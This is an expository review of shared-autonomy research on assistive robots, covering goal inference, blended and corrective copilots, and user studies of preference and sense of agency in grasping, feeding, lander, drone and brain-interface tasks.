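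Participants used the new method in very different ways. Some of those who liked it let the arm do most of the moving and pushed only to correct its choice of object. One of them never steered along one horizontal direction in any of the three trials, because the arm always moved toward all the objects in that direction by itself. Several of those who preferred blending spent much of their effort pushing against the robot.

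Javdani and colleagues checked whether the robot was heading for the wrong object in those cases by calculating, for one participant who preferred blending, what it would have done had it known the true goal. The participant's pushes sometimes opposed that motion too. They infer that the cost function did not describe how this person wanted to do the task. So a robot that knows the right goal can still choose a path its user would rather not take, and better goal inference would not fix that. Even so, this participant finished faster with the assistance they opposed than with blending.

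Participants' comments were consistent with this. One said hindsight optimization took more practice but was a little faster after that, and still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Another began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Participants had very little time to learn each method in three recorded grasps, so a longer study might have found a different average.

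The participant who stopped steering in one direction also violated the model's assumption that people steer as though they had no help, by deliberately leaving part of the job to the arm. In the thesis, Javdani extended the method so that the robot learns how users behave while it assists them and plans accordingly.

### Feeding: a task with more to share

In the next study, the robot held a fork, and the user wanted to eat one of several bites of food on a plate. Javdani's group recruited 23 people and compared four control methods: direct teleoperation, full autonomy, and two methods in between, blending and hindsight optimization.

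Predict-then-act assistance is poorly suited to a plate of food because the bites lie close together, so a push toward one also looks like a push toward its neighbors. The predictor's confidence was too low for any assistance during 69% of the execution time on average, and it first reached the required threshold after 29.4 seconds.

With hindsight optimization, the robot began helping while several bites were still possible targets. It turned the fork to the right angle and brought it close to the plate, which every bite required. Users commented that this early help was the most useful part, because those two steps took the longest. Javdani reports that across his user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less effort with hindsight optimization than with methods that predicted a single goal first.

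The feeding task therefore suits hindsight optimization unusually well, since most of the work is the same for every goal. If the possible goals lay in opposite directions, the pulls toward them would mostly cancel, and the method would help little until the user had made their intention fairly clear.

People may also want a different kind of help in harder tasks. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, cite work by Javdani's group as evidence that people prefer blending in simple tasks, where it leaves them more control. This fits the results with HERB.

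Opinions of full autonomy are harder to interpret because the robot chose a bite without regard to which one the person wanted. Someone who wanted melon and got carrot could dislike full autonomy even if they didn't care about steering the robot. Dislike of the method could therefore reflect a wish for control, a wish for the right food, or both. To separate the two, the experimenters would have had to tell the autonomous robot which bite to fetch.

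Early help causes fewer control problems when the person and the robot don't steer the same device. In another experiment by Javdani's group, a person wrapped one box while a robot stamped another. If the person's hand was moving toward the green or the white box, the robot could start on a different box without working out which of those two the person would take. People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than when it had to predict a single box first.

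### Stuck at the nearer bottle

User studies cover only a few arrangements of objects, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a program to search for situations in which hindsight optimization fails. The program placed bottles on a simulated table, generated a user's inputs with varying amounts of error, and kept the scenarios in which the robot took longest to reach the right bottle. Each search tried 10,000 scenarios.

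Predictably, the robot went to the wrong bottle when the inputs were very noisy and the bottles stood close together. But the search also found failures with a simulated user who steered almost perfectly. When the user wanted a bottle directly behind another, the robot stopped at the front one and stayed there while the user kept steering toward the one at the back.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the part of the cost function that lowers the cost per step near an object. As soon as the hand came near the front bottle on its way to the back one, the cost of reaching the front bottle dropped sharply, and the robot's belief shifted toward that bottle. Updating the belief only from the user's inputs did not prevent this, because the robot still evaluates each input from the hand's current position, which its own motion helped determine.

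The simulated user also pushed more gently as the hand approached each point along the intended path. These pushes were too weak to overcome the robot's pull toward the front bottle, so the two canceled and the arm got stuck. The user could free it by pushing at full force, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis conclude that a real person would always reach the goal eventually, but only by pushing against the robot. They reproduced such failures on a real arm with joystick input.

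Removing the shrinking part of the cost solved the problem in both examples they examined, but it would also remove the help with lining up a grasp. They suggest making the distance at which the cost begins to shrink depend on how far apart the objects are, penalizing actions that lead to extreme confidence, or allowing for the user changing their mind. The same kind of search confirmed Trautman's objection that blending two safe commands can cause a collision, and hindsight optimization avoided that collision.

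### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Hindsight optimization needs a list of possible goals and a cost function for each. Three objects on a table are easy to list, but in a kitchen someone holding a sponge might clean a plate, wipe the counter or put the sponge down, and the options change after each action. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the list and keep updating it.

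Their system is a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses and repeatedly reweighting and replacing them. Each guess, or particle, is a goal such as opening the oven. The language model receives a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected, and it makes many proposals in parallel. The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered:

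coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals so far)

The system stops collecting proposals when coverage reaches 0.95. For example, if only one of 20 proposals names a goal that no other proposal repeats, coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The system discards that goal and keeps the rest. Each remaining goal's starting weight is its share of the remaining proposals.

The system then uses the user's joystick commands to reweight the goals by Bayes' rule. A goal gains weight when the command points the same way as the motion the robot would make for that goal. This motion may not be a straight line to an object. To open the oven, for instance, the robot has to line up with the door and then pull. No weight may exceed 0.95, so the system can still change its estimate. If the command points away from the motions for all the goals, for example because the user is reaching for a sugar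 bowl that isn't among them, the robot stops helping and leaves the user in control of the arm. The language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

The assistance is restrained. The robot does nothing until its belief in one goal passes 0.8, and then it supplies only 10% of the command. In the cup scene, it would begin helping after the second push, whereas hindsight optimization would already take the common step after the first. If the user pushed right at 2 centimeters per second and the robot's command was 4 centimeters per second to the left, the hand would still move right at 1.4 centimeters per second. The user alone opens and closes the gripper. When the user lets go of the joystick, the robot's command is the only one left, which is presumably how such a small share can still save work.

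Fu and colleagues thus return to predict-then-act with blending. Their approach is new in where the goals come from and how the robot learns to pursue them. The language model writes a short program for each kind of task and revises it using the movements the user made last time.

Twelve people did tabletop tasks with this system, with direct teleoperation, and with two other recent systems. One was SAPS, the blending system by Zhou and colleagues, which never infers a goal from the joystick. The other was CASPER (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which runs a vision-language model several times in the background and, when enough of the answers agree, asks the user to confirm the predicted task. If the user confirms, the robot takes over and completes the task.

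| Method | How it decides what to do | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimization | Weighs all listed goals | A command that the robot adds to |
| CASPER | Waits for agreement, then asks | A veto, then no steering until the task is done |
| SAPS | Runs a pretrained model and infers no goal | A share of the command, or all of it, depending on the version |
| Fu and colleagues | Waits for 0.8 belief in a proposed goal | 90% of the command and the gripper |

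Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new system, and the twelfth preferred direct teleoperation. Participants complained that SAPS often resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong predictions. They found the new system about as intuitive as direct teleoperation and more intuitive than the other two. It also inferred their goals more accurately than CASPER and spent more of its time helping.

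Both competitors, CASPER and SAPS, had done much better in their own developers' studies. CASPER's 13 participants completed 88.9% of their tasks with it, against 76.4% with direct teleoperation and 45% or less with two older assistants that often misjudged the goal. Zhou and colleagues found that SAPS raised success on a real arm from 34.5% with direct teleoperation to as much as 77.4%, and none of the 13 participants in that experiment ranked direct teleoperation first. The SAPS version with the highest success rate gave users complete control whenever they touched the joystick. The complaints in the 2026 study therefore concern these systems as Fu and colleagues set them up, on tasks that Fu and colleagues chose.

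Part of the comparison was also uneven. In a scene that no system had been prepared for, participants repeated the tasks three times with the new system so that it could learn from their corrections. It reached 100% success by the third round, while SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. But the new system's success depended on the users' earlier work, since they had to steer through the entire task in the first round.

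People preferred the new system even though their success rates and completion times were similar to those with direct teleoperation. They did spend less time steering. In the grasping study, hindsight optimization made people faster, but they still tended to prefer blending. Fu and colleagues did not test hindsight optimization, and the two studies differ in almost everything else, so they can't establish that people prefer an assistant that waits. But participants in both objected to having to push against a robot, and they rarely have to when the robot supplies only a tenth of the command.

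## Changing the user's action only when it is bad enough: the lander and drone studies

The robots in the grasping studies added their own motion whether or not the person needed it. An assistant can instead carry out the user's input unless it is bad enough to change. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an assistant, which starts without a list of goals, a model of the user's behavior or equations for the vehicle's motion.

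The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The player can see the flags, but the assistant, called the copilot, receives only the craft's position, speed and tilt, and whether its legs are touching the ground. The copilot can learn to fly by practicing, but because the flags move every round, it can learn where to land only from the player's key presses.

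### The nearest acceptable action

The copilot uses Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in the long run. A neural network estimates Q(s, h, a), the value of executing action a when the craft is in state s and the human's input is h. (Q was a cost in the earlier formulas, but here higher is better.) Part of the reward, such as the penalties for speed and tilt, is the same for every player. The rest comes at the end of the round, as a large bonus for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing. Because the values depend on h, the network can learn that pressing left usually means the flags are to the left, without representing a goal.

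The copilot discards every action whose value is too far below the best one, and executes whichever remaining action is most similar to h. It keeps an action a if

Q(s, h, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions available, and α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. A larger α leaves more control to the user here, whereas in policy blending it gave more to the robot. Similarity is the number of controls on which two actions agree.

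For example, a simplified craft might steer left or right with its engine on or off. The player steers left with the engine off, an action the copilot scores at 5.

| Action | Value | Controls matching the player's | α = 0.3 (cutoff 7) | α = 0.6 (cutoff 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, engine on | 10 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| Left, engine on | 8 | 1 | **Executed** | Kept |
| Left, engine off (player's input) | 5 | 2 | Discarded | **Executed** |
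| Right, engine off | 0 | 1 | Discarded | Discarded |

At a tolerance of 0.3, the copilot turns the engine on but keeps steering left, giving up 2 units of value to stay closer to the player's input. At 0.6, it passes the input through unchanged. A tolerance of 0 allows only the best action, and a tolerance of 1 amounts to direct teleoperation.

The copilot therefore uses the player's input twice, as evidence about the landing site and as the action to stay close to. Trautman objected to a similar double use in blending. Reddy and colleagues have a practical reason for it, since people steer by watching the effects of their own inputs. If a player keeps pressing left and the craft keeps going right, they lose the feedback they need to choose the next key, and their inputs get worse. The copilot then performs worse too, because those inputs are its only source of information about the flags.

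Subtracting Q_min keeps the rule working when all the values are negative, and it means that shifting or rescaling all the values doesn't change the copilot's decisions. But it also makes "bad enough" depend on the other actions available at that moment, so the copilot can override an input that is nearly as good as the best action, or accept a much worse one because another option is catastrophic. Suppose the four values were 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. At a tolerance of 0.3 the cutoff would be 9.91, and the copilot would override an input worth 9.8 to gain only 0.2. If the worst action were instead worth −90, the cutoff would fall to −20, and an input worth 5 would pass.

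### Commands and clues

Reddy and colleagues first tried the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot is a skilled player that repeats its last action 85% of the time, as someone with slow reactions might. The noisy pilot is equally skilled but presses a random key 30% of the time. The third pilot only signals the direction of the flags, by firing the side thruster that points toward them. It ignores gravity and never uses the main engine.

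| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Noisy | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Signaling | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| None (copilot alone) | – | 0.03 | – | 0.16 |

In these trials, the copilot's tolerance was different for each pilot, and it was 0.8 for the laggy one. In a separate set of trials, Reddy and colleagues changed the reward to better suit the signaling pilot and then varied the tolerance. A tolerance of about 0.5 worked best for the laggy and noisy pilots, and 0 worked best for the signaling pilot.

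With zero tolerance, the copilot still uses each input to infer where the flags are, but it never executes an action merely because it resembles the input. This suits the signaling pilot, whose inputs indicate the landing site but would let the craft fall if executed. Most of the laggy and noisy pilots' inputs come from a skilled player, so they are worth executing unless something has gone wrong. How far an assistant should defer therefore depends on what the input is for, and two users with the same goal and the same failure rate may need opposite settings.

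A copilot also has to learn to read clues. Reddy and colleagues trained each copilot with one pilot and tested it with others too. The copilot trained with the signaling pilot landed that pilot's craft in 46 of 100 rounds, while copilots trained with the laggy and noisy pilots landed it in 0 and 10. Training on clues carried over much better to pilots who give commands, since the copilot trained with the signaling pilot helped the laggy and noisy pilots about as much as copilots trained with those pilots did.

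Explicit goal inference is still useful. When Reddy and colleagues gave the copilot the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the laggy pilot, inferring the goal by Bayes' rule worked better than feeding the raw inputs to the network.

### Twelve people with a lander and four with a drone

Twelve people then played 20 practice rounds, followed by 30 rounds alone and 30 with a copilot. Reddy and colleagues gave the craft sturdier legs because the original game was too hard for people. They set the tolerance at 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and at 0 otherwise, so the copilot flew the craft by itself whenever the player let go.

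Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Players found it especially helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

Every team of player and copilot also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more often. A copilot that doesn't know where the flags are can avoid crashing by hovering until time runs out, while a player trying to reach a particular spot has to take risks. A tolerance of 0.6 also lets some bad inputs through.

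Whether the extra crashes are acceptable depends on how bad a crash is compared with how good a successful landing is. In the simulated trials with the laggy pilot, the team gained 26 percentage points of success over the copilot alone and added 3 points of crashes, so the team is the better choice unless a crash is more than about nine times as bad as a landing is good. With the signaling pilot, the team gained 3 points of success and added 49 points of crashes, so the copilot alone would be the better choice even if a crash were only a tenth as bad as a landing is good.

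The second study used a real four-rotor drone. Four people had to land it on a pad within 30 seconds with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. They saw only the camera's view. The copilot's input included the pad's location but not which object the person wanted to look at.

People rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. Again, the team both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were only four participants.

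The tolerance in the drone study was 1 while a person pressed a key and 0 while they didn't, so the copilot never corrected a command. People turned the camera toward the object first, then released the keys and let the copilot fly. The study shows the value of dividing a task between a person who knows the goal and a machine that flies well, but only the lander study tested with people whether a machine should replace bad inputs.

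### The smallest correction that keeps the craft in the air

Reddy and colleagues' copilot needs a reward that depends on the pilot's goal, so it must be retrained for each new task. One way to avoid this is to reward empowerment, a measure of how much the pilot's actions can influence future states. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) instead rewards only what any pilot would want, mainly not crashing or flying out of bounds.

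Their copilot adds a correction r, called the residual, to the human's input h, so the craft executes h + r. Training looks for the policy that

minimizes the average size of r, subject to expected general reward ≥ d

where d is a required level of safe flying. The constraint alone would not be enough, because a copilot could avoid every collision by canceling all of the driver's inputs and leaving the car parked. Making the correction as small as possible is meant to leave the choice of destination to the person, including destinations they make up on the way.

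Sixteen people tried one such copilot in Lunar Lander and in a second game where they had to fly to a floating target. The copilot was not told which game they were playing, yet it raised success in both. With its help, lander players succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 30% to 80% for Reddy and colleagues' players, though Schaff and Walter caution that the two versions of the game differed. All sixteen lander players preferred it to a placebo copilot that did nothing, and they rated it as more consistent even though the placebo behaved the same way every time.

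In a simulated drone task, the copilot significantly reduced crashes for 11 of 16 people but significantly raised success for only 7. Participants often remarked that it overrode their commands in order to steady the drone, and they ran out of time more often as a result.

This problem was much worse for some simulated pilots. A copilot trained with a laggy pilot reduced a noisy drone pilot's crashes from 21% to 8%, but it also reduced successful flights from 77% to 1%. It satisfied the constraint in a way that left the pilot almost unable to go anywhere. The penalty on large corrections did not prevent this, and the copilot received no reward for reaching the target. Training with imitations of real novices gave better results, and Schaff and Walter conclude that the training pilot must resemble the people the copilot will later help.

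### Adding noise and taking it away

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a copilot without any pilot or reward. They use only recordings of successful expert flights to many different landing sites, with the sites deleted from the data.

They use a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to expert actions in small steps and teaches the network to remove it. If the network starts from pure noise, it produces an action an expert might take in that state, but one that has nothing to do with what the user wants. Yoneda and colleagues therefore start from the user's action, add only part of the noise, and let the network remove it again:

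noisy action = √(1 − v) × user's action + √v × random noise

The variance v grows with the number of noising steps. The designer sets γ, the fraction of steps to use. With 50 steps in all, γ = 0.4 means adding 20 steps of noise and then removing 20.

In the cup scene, suppose the person's shaky push is slightly closer to a reach for cup A than for cup B, and the recordings contain smooth reaches for both. A little noise leaves the push on A's side, and the network turns it into a smooth reach for A. A lot of noise erases the push's direction, so the hand may go to either cup. Yoneda and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity to the user's action and conformity to expert behavior. They saw it in a simple navigation task where the pilot always wanted the goal on the left. At middling values of γ, most runs reached that goal smoothly, but near γ = 1 the runs split evenly between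 left and right.

In Lunar Lander, the success rate rose as γ increased, peaked, and then fell. At γ = 0.4, a laggy pilot's success rate rose from 21% to 75% and a noisy pilot's from 21% to 68%. Skilled pilots had less to gain. In a block-pushing task, assistance at γ = 0.2 lowered an expert's success rate from 99% to 95%.

This copilot also raised the success rate of seventeen people in the lander game from 1.8% to 32.4%. They rated it above direct teleoperation on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including responsiveness and trustworthiness. But in the simulated trials, a pilot that did nothing succeeded 27% of the time with the copilot and crashed 19% of the time, while the people crashed 61% of the time. The simulated and human trials may not match exactly, but most of the gain in success could have come from the copilot's ability to fly, with the players' knowledge of the landing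 site adding only a little.

People could contribute more in an easier task with a real robot arm. Fourteen participants used the arm to place a disk on one of two posts, and the copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and cut the time they took by almost a third.

The random noise can push an action toward the wrong goal, and removing it takes many steps. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a consistency model, a network trained to reproduce the result of the full noise-removal process in one step. Its copilot adds no noise. It treats the user's action as an expert action that already contains noise, and replaces it with the expert action it most likely came from. If experts pass an obstacle on either side and the user steers slightly left, the ideal result is the left-hand route, so this method should avoid averaging the two safe commands and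 crashing. In the lander trials with a laggy pilot, it took about 1 millisecond per action, compared with 14 for diffusion.

| Simulated lander pilot | Success alone | With partial diffusion | With FlashBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 40% | 76% | 88% |
| Noisy | 26% | 56% | 85% |
| Slow | 75% | 93% | 80% |

The landing pad was fixed in these trials, so they measured how well the copilots corrected bad flying, not whether they respected the pilot's choice of where to land. The slow pilot makes every expert move at about half strength. FlashBack may have helped this pilot less because a weak push already looks like a gentle expert push, leaving the copilot nothing obvious to correct. If so, staying close to the user's input preserves a habitual error, much as executing the predicted next action does.

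FlashBack's advantage was largest in precise work. When a simulated arm had to plug in a charger with half a millimeter of clearance, pilots never succeeded with partial diffusion, even those who succeeded in 17% to 32% of attempts alone. FlashBack raised those success rates to between 29% and 70%. Ten people used FlashBack to insert pegs with a real arm, watching through a side camera that gave them little sense of depth. They succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts with the copilot and 40 of 60 without it, and took about four seconds less on average with it.

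All the methods trained on expert recordings are limited by what those recordings contain. Yoneda and colleagues assume that the recordings include whatever the user wants, and Sun and colleagues warn that a copilot trained on clean expert data may reject safe but unconventional motions. Such a copilot changes actions because they are unusual, whereas Reddy and colleagues' rule changes actions that are expected to turn out badly.

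### Steering by brain signals

Electrical signals measured through the scalp are a much poorer input than a keyboard. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied three healthy people and a man whose legs are paralyzed. Participants signaled each direction by making or attempting a particular movement. The paralyzed man tried to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up, and kept still to go down.

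Lee and colleagues argue that a copilot can make up for the weak signal because most everyday movements are toward one of a few targets, such as a button on a screen or a cup on a table. A rough indication of direction may then be enough to identify the target. Freehand drawing has no such targets, so the copilot would leave the person in direct control.

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. One copilot helped participants move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, it multiplied the paralyzed man's rate of reaching targets by 3.9 and the healthy participants' rate by 2.1.

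The other copilot worked with a robot arm that the person steered. A camera located the blocks and the crosses marking where to put them. Whenever the robot's hand came within 2.54 centimeters of a block or a cross, the arm picked up or put down a block automatically. When the task was to move a single block to a given cross, the paralyzed man succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The healthy participants succeeded in 63 of 80 trials with the copilot and in 25 of 80 without it.

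He did much better at moving four blocks in a set order, with a success rate of 93% according to the review. He completed seven of these sequences, so 93% can't be the share he got entirely right, but it would match 26 of 28 blocks ending up in the correct place. The same assistance can be much more useful when its mistakes are easy to undo, which is one likely reason for the difference. In the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and move it, whereas a single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere.

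In four of the seven sequences, the arm also checked which block or cross best matched the direction of his signal before it acted, to confirm his intention. The check backfired because it relied on the same unreliable signal that had made a copilot necessary. Twice the arm failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block.

The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but could not read their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. The results therefore come from people whose signals were already usable, and don't show how much a copilot could help people with weaker signals.

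## Do people want the help that works best? Studies of preference and control

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built an assistant to improve performance and then asked people what they thought of it. Their opinions often didn't match performance, as in the grasping study and on HERB's easy tasks. Several groups have focused on this mismatch by having people use one kind of control for weeks, tune their own assistance, or set its level with a dial.

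### Three weeks of manual or autonomous control

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, taught ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch household objects with a robot arm. Most of them could not grasp any of the six objects without help. Participants were randomly assigned to manual or autonomous control and had one session of an hour or two each week for three weeks. The manual group moved and turned the robot's hand with on-screen buttons. The autonomous group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went and grasped it.

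The autonomous group needed far fewer clicks. It was also faster over the three weeks as a whole, but the difference in speed was significant only for objects on a shelf near the floor, according to *Clinical Activities* (Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF). The manual group kept getting faster. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that completion times were comparable by the end, so by then autonomy saved people effort but little or no time.

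At the end, an occupational therapist gave each person a questionnaire about how the arm affected their life, scored from −3 (worst effect) to 3 (best).

| Average score | Manual group | Autonomous group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Overall (standard deviation) | 2.19 (0.22) | 2.00 (0.67) |

The overall difference of 0.19 is small compared with the spread within the autonomous group, and the autonomous group scored higher on self-esteem, where one might expect doing it yourself to matter most. Collier and colleagues describe the participants as comparing the two kinds of control, but each person trained with only one, so the scores don't show which they would have chosen. The best-supported result, which Kim and colleagues stress in 2012, is that autonomy saved a great deal of effort without a matching gain in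 satisfaction.

### Asking for more help or less

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let people choose how much a robot arm helped them. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, steered an arm that blended their commands with its own. Three numbers determined the robot's share of the command: the confidence at which it began to help, the confidence at which its share stopped growing, and the largest share it could take. Each person first tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of help. They then asked aloud for "more" or "less", an operator changed the numbers, and they tried again until they were satisfied. This process took about ten minutes on average.

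Everyone did this for two tasks, reaching for an object to grasp and reaching for a bowl to scoop from, for 34 rounds of tuning in total. In 7 rounds, the person's chosen setting was slower than the highest preset by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more switches between control modes. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply minimizing time or effort, because people had already tried a setting that did better on both.

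The count of slower rounds is weak evidence for this. Each average came from only three trials, and if the two settings had been equally fast, chance would put roughly one round in five past that margin, which is about what happened. The changes participants made when they tuned the arm again for the second task are more convincing. The uninjured participants reduced the help (p = 0.006) even though their performance got worse. The participants with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020), became faster and needed fewer mode switches. With only four injured participants, their result could easily change in a larger study, but it suggests that able-bodied volunteers' preferences may be the opposite of those of the people who need the arm.

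### Deciding each step of a meal

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot with a fork fed pieces of fruit to ten people with severe mobility impairments. In the least automated version, the person chose the fruit, whether the fork should enter it straight or tilted, the angle at which the fork should approach their mouth, and when it should come. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of the last three decisions itself. The robot arm carried out all the movements in every version, so the study was about who makes the decisions rather than who steers the arm.

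Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between versions of the robot in how much control people felt they had or how willing they were to use it daily. They conclude that more autonomy is not always better. But with ten participants, the study could have missed a real preference. Handing the robot a single decision also didn't reduce the effort people reported, so they had little reason to prefer the more automated versions.

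None of this suggests that people wanted to steer the fork themselves. One participant, who had access to a robot arm without automation, estimated that eating one piece of fruit with it would take him about 45 minutes, whereas the feeding robot took a minute and a half on average. Another wanted to give one command and set the robot's speed, because people eat at different speeds, but leave everything else to the robot. Participants with more severe impairments also gave the robot significantly higher ratings for control, effort and usefulness than those with milder ones.

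Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot. They also showed no significant preference, but a video leaves out most of what it is like to be fed by a robot.

### A dial for the robot's share

Collier and colleagues studied how the robot's share of control affects the sense of agency. Their 24 participants used a joystick to move a robot arm to objects on a table. The robot had the correct target from the start, and its command always pointed straight at it. Blending the two commands changed only the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped whenever the person let go. So even at a robot share of 1, which Collier and colleagues call full autonomy, the person decided when the arm moved and how fast.

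In the first part of the study, the experimenters set the robot's share, α, without telling participants what it was. Each person made five pairs of grasps and said which grasp in each pair had more help. Most could tell when α differed by 0.2 or more, but not when it differed by 0.1. After each pair, they rated the second grasp against four statements on a five-point scale. One statement was that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will".

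Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. The drop was significant at each step between 0.25 and 0.75, but not from 0 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 1. Users may therefore feel little loss of control when the robot supplies the first quarter of the command or takes over the last quarter.

Higher levels of help also made the hand's path shorter. Across the 120 rated grasps, people tended to feel more in control when the hand took a longer, less efficient path (a correlation of 0.52). Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between control and performance.

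But the correlation pools grasps made at five levels of help. Raising α straightens the path, because the robot's command points straight at the target, and it also lowers felt control. These two effects would produce a correlation even if felt control and efficiency were unrelated at any given level. In some grasps with a high α, the path was nearly straight and the agency score was above the neutral midpoint, so a person can at least sometimes move efficiently and still feel in control.

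### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues call their proposed live measure of agency the disagreement angle. For a user's command u and an executed command a, it is

θ = arctan2(|a × u|, a · u)

The length of the cross product, |a × u|, is largest when the two commands are perpendicular, and the dot product, a · u, is largest when they point the same way. Together they give the angle between the commands, from 0° to 180°, which depends only on their directions. The table shows the result when the user's and the robot's commands are equally strong.

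| Robot's share, α | Commands point the same way | Commands 30° apart | Commands 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0° | 7° | 18° |
| 0.5 | 0° | 15° | 45° |
| 0.75 | 0° | 23° | 72° |
| 1 | 0° | 30° | 90° |

The angle therefore depends on both α and how much the robot and the user disagree. A robot could keep the angle below some limit by helping more when it agrees with the user and less when it disagrees.

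In the study, the largest average angles came from grasps with agency scores below the midpoint. But α affects both the angle and the scores, much as it does with path length, so this doesn't show that the angle predicts felt control any better than α alone. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle tracks an immediate feeling of control, but they compared it with a survey, which by their own account measures the separate judgment people make when they think about it afterwards.

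The measure also suits their arm better than it suits many other robot arms, because theirs moved only when the person pushed the joystick. A robot using hindsight optimization can cross half the table while the joystick is at rest, and then there is no user command to compare with the robot's motion.

### What people did with the dial

In the second part of the study, participants controlled α themselves with a dial. They grasped a water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which needed precise alignment. The experimenters told them that speed didn't matter. The dial started at 0.5 in each trial, and participants could turn it before or during the grasp.

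The average level was at or close to 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20%, and exactly 0 in only 5%. Participants made no change during the movement in two thirds of trials, and made one large enough to notice in just 16%.

Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the dial's starting position may have drawn people toward 0.5, and that adjusting the dial while steering may have been too much work. Many participants may therefore have had no strong preference for half control. The default can't explain the trials at the two extremes, and about four times as many of those were near full autonomy as at direct teleoperation. This is surprising, because people's sense of agency drops as the robot's share of control rises. Participants may have felt that loss and decided it was worth it, or being able to start and stop the arm with the joystick may have been enough for them.

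The participants came from a university research pool, and more than half were between 18 and 24. Collier and colleagues warn that the findings can't be applied directly to disabled users of assistive devices, who may experience agency differently.

### When help leaves people feeling in control

More automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people in two experiments used a joystick to keep a cursor on the center of a moving bar. They weren't told that the computer removed part of their error. At 33% automation, for example, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off center appeared 67 pixels off.

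Ueda and colleagues' participants felt more in control at 33% automation than with no help. From 66% to 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those without help, and they were lower only at 95% and above. These percentages can't be compared with Collier and colleagues' α, because they measure the share of the error removed, while α is a share of the command. But Ueda and colleagues' participants still felt in control when the computer was removing most of the error.

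Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found a similar effect when people steered a dot into a square. Participants felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken key presses than when it carried out every command. This help was somewhat like that of the lander copilots, which replaced bad inputs. Ueda and colleagues note that another group later found the same effect with participants who knew about the help.

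One reason may be that people take success as a sign that they were in control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) tested this by having people steer a dot to a target that changed color unpredictably. The color on arrival decided whether the trial counted as a success, so the steering was nearly identical in successes and failures. People still reported more control after successes.

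This could explain part of the conflict with the robot-arm results. In the tracking task, the help moved the cursor to where the person was trying to put it, and they could take credit for the better result. Someone using the robot arm to reach for a can may see its hand leave the route they had in mind, with no effect on whether they get the can. Collier and colleagues also asked their participants to watch for the robot's contribution, while Ueda and colleagues hid the computer's contribution from theirs.

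The amount and kind of help also affect how much control people feel. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. The experiment inferred people's sense of agency from their estimates of the delay between their click and a tone. Mild help did not reduce it, but medium and high levels of help did. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which the computer replaced the pilot's decisions instead of improving how well the pilot carried them out. The same kind of measure showed agency weakening step by step as the computer took over choosing a new heading, entering it and executing it.

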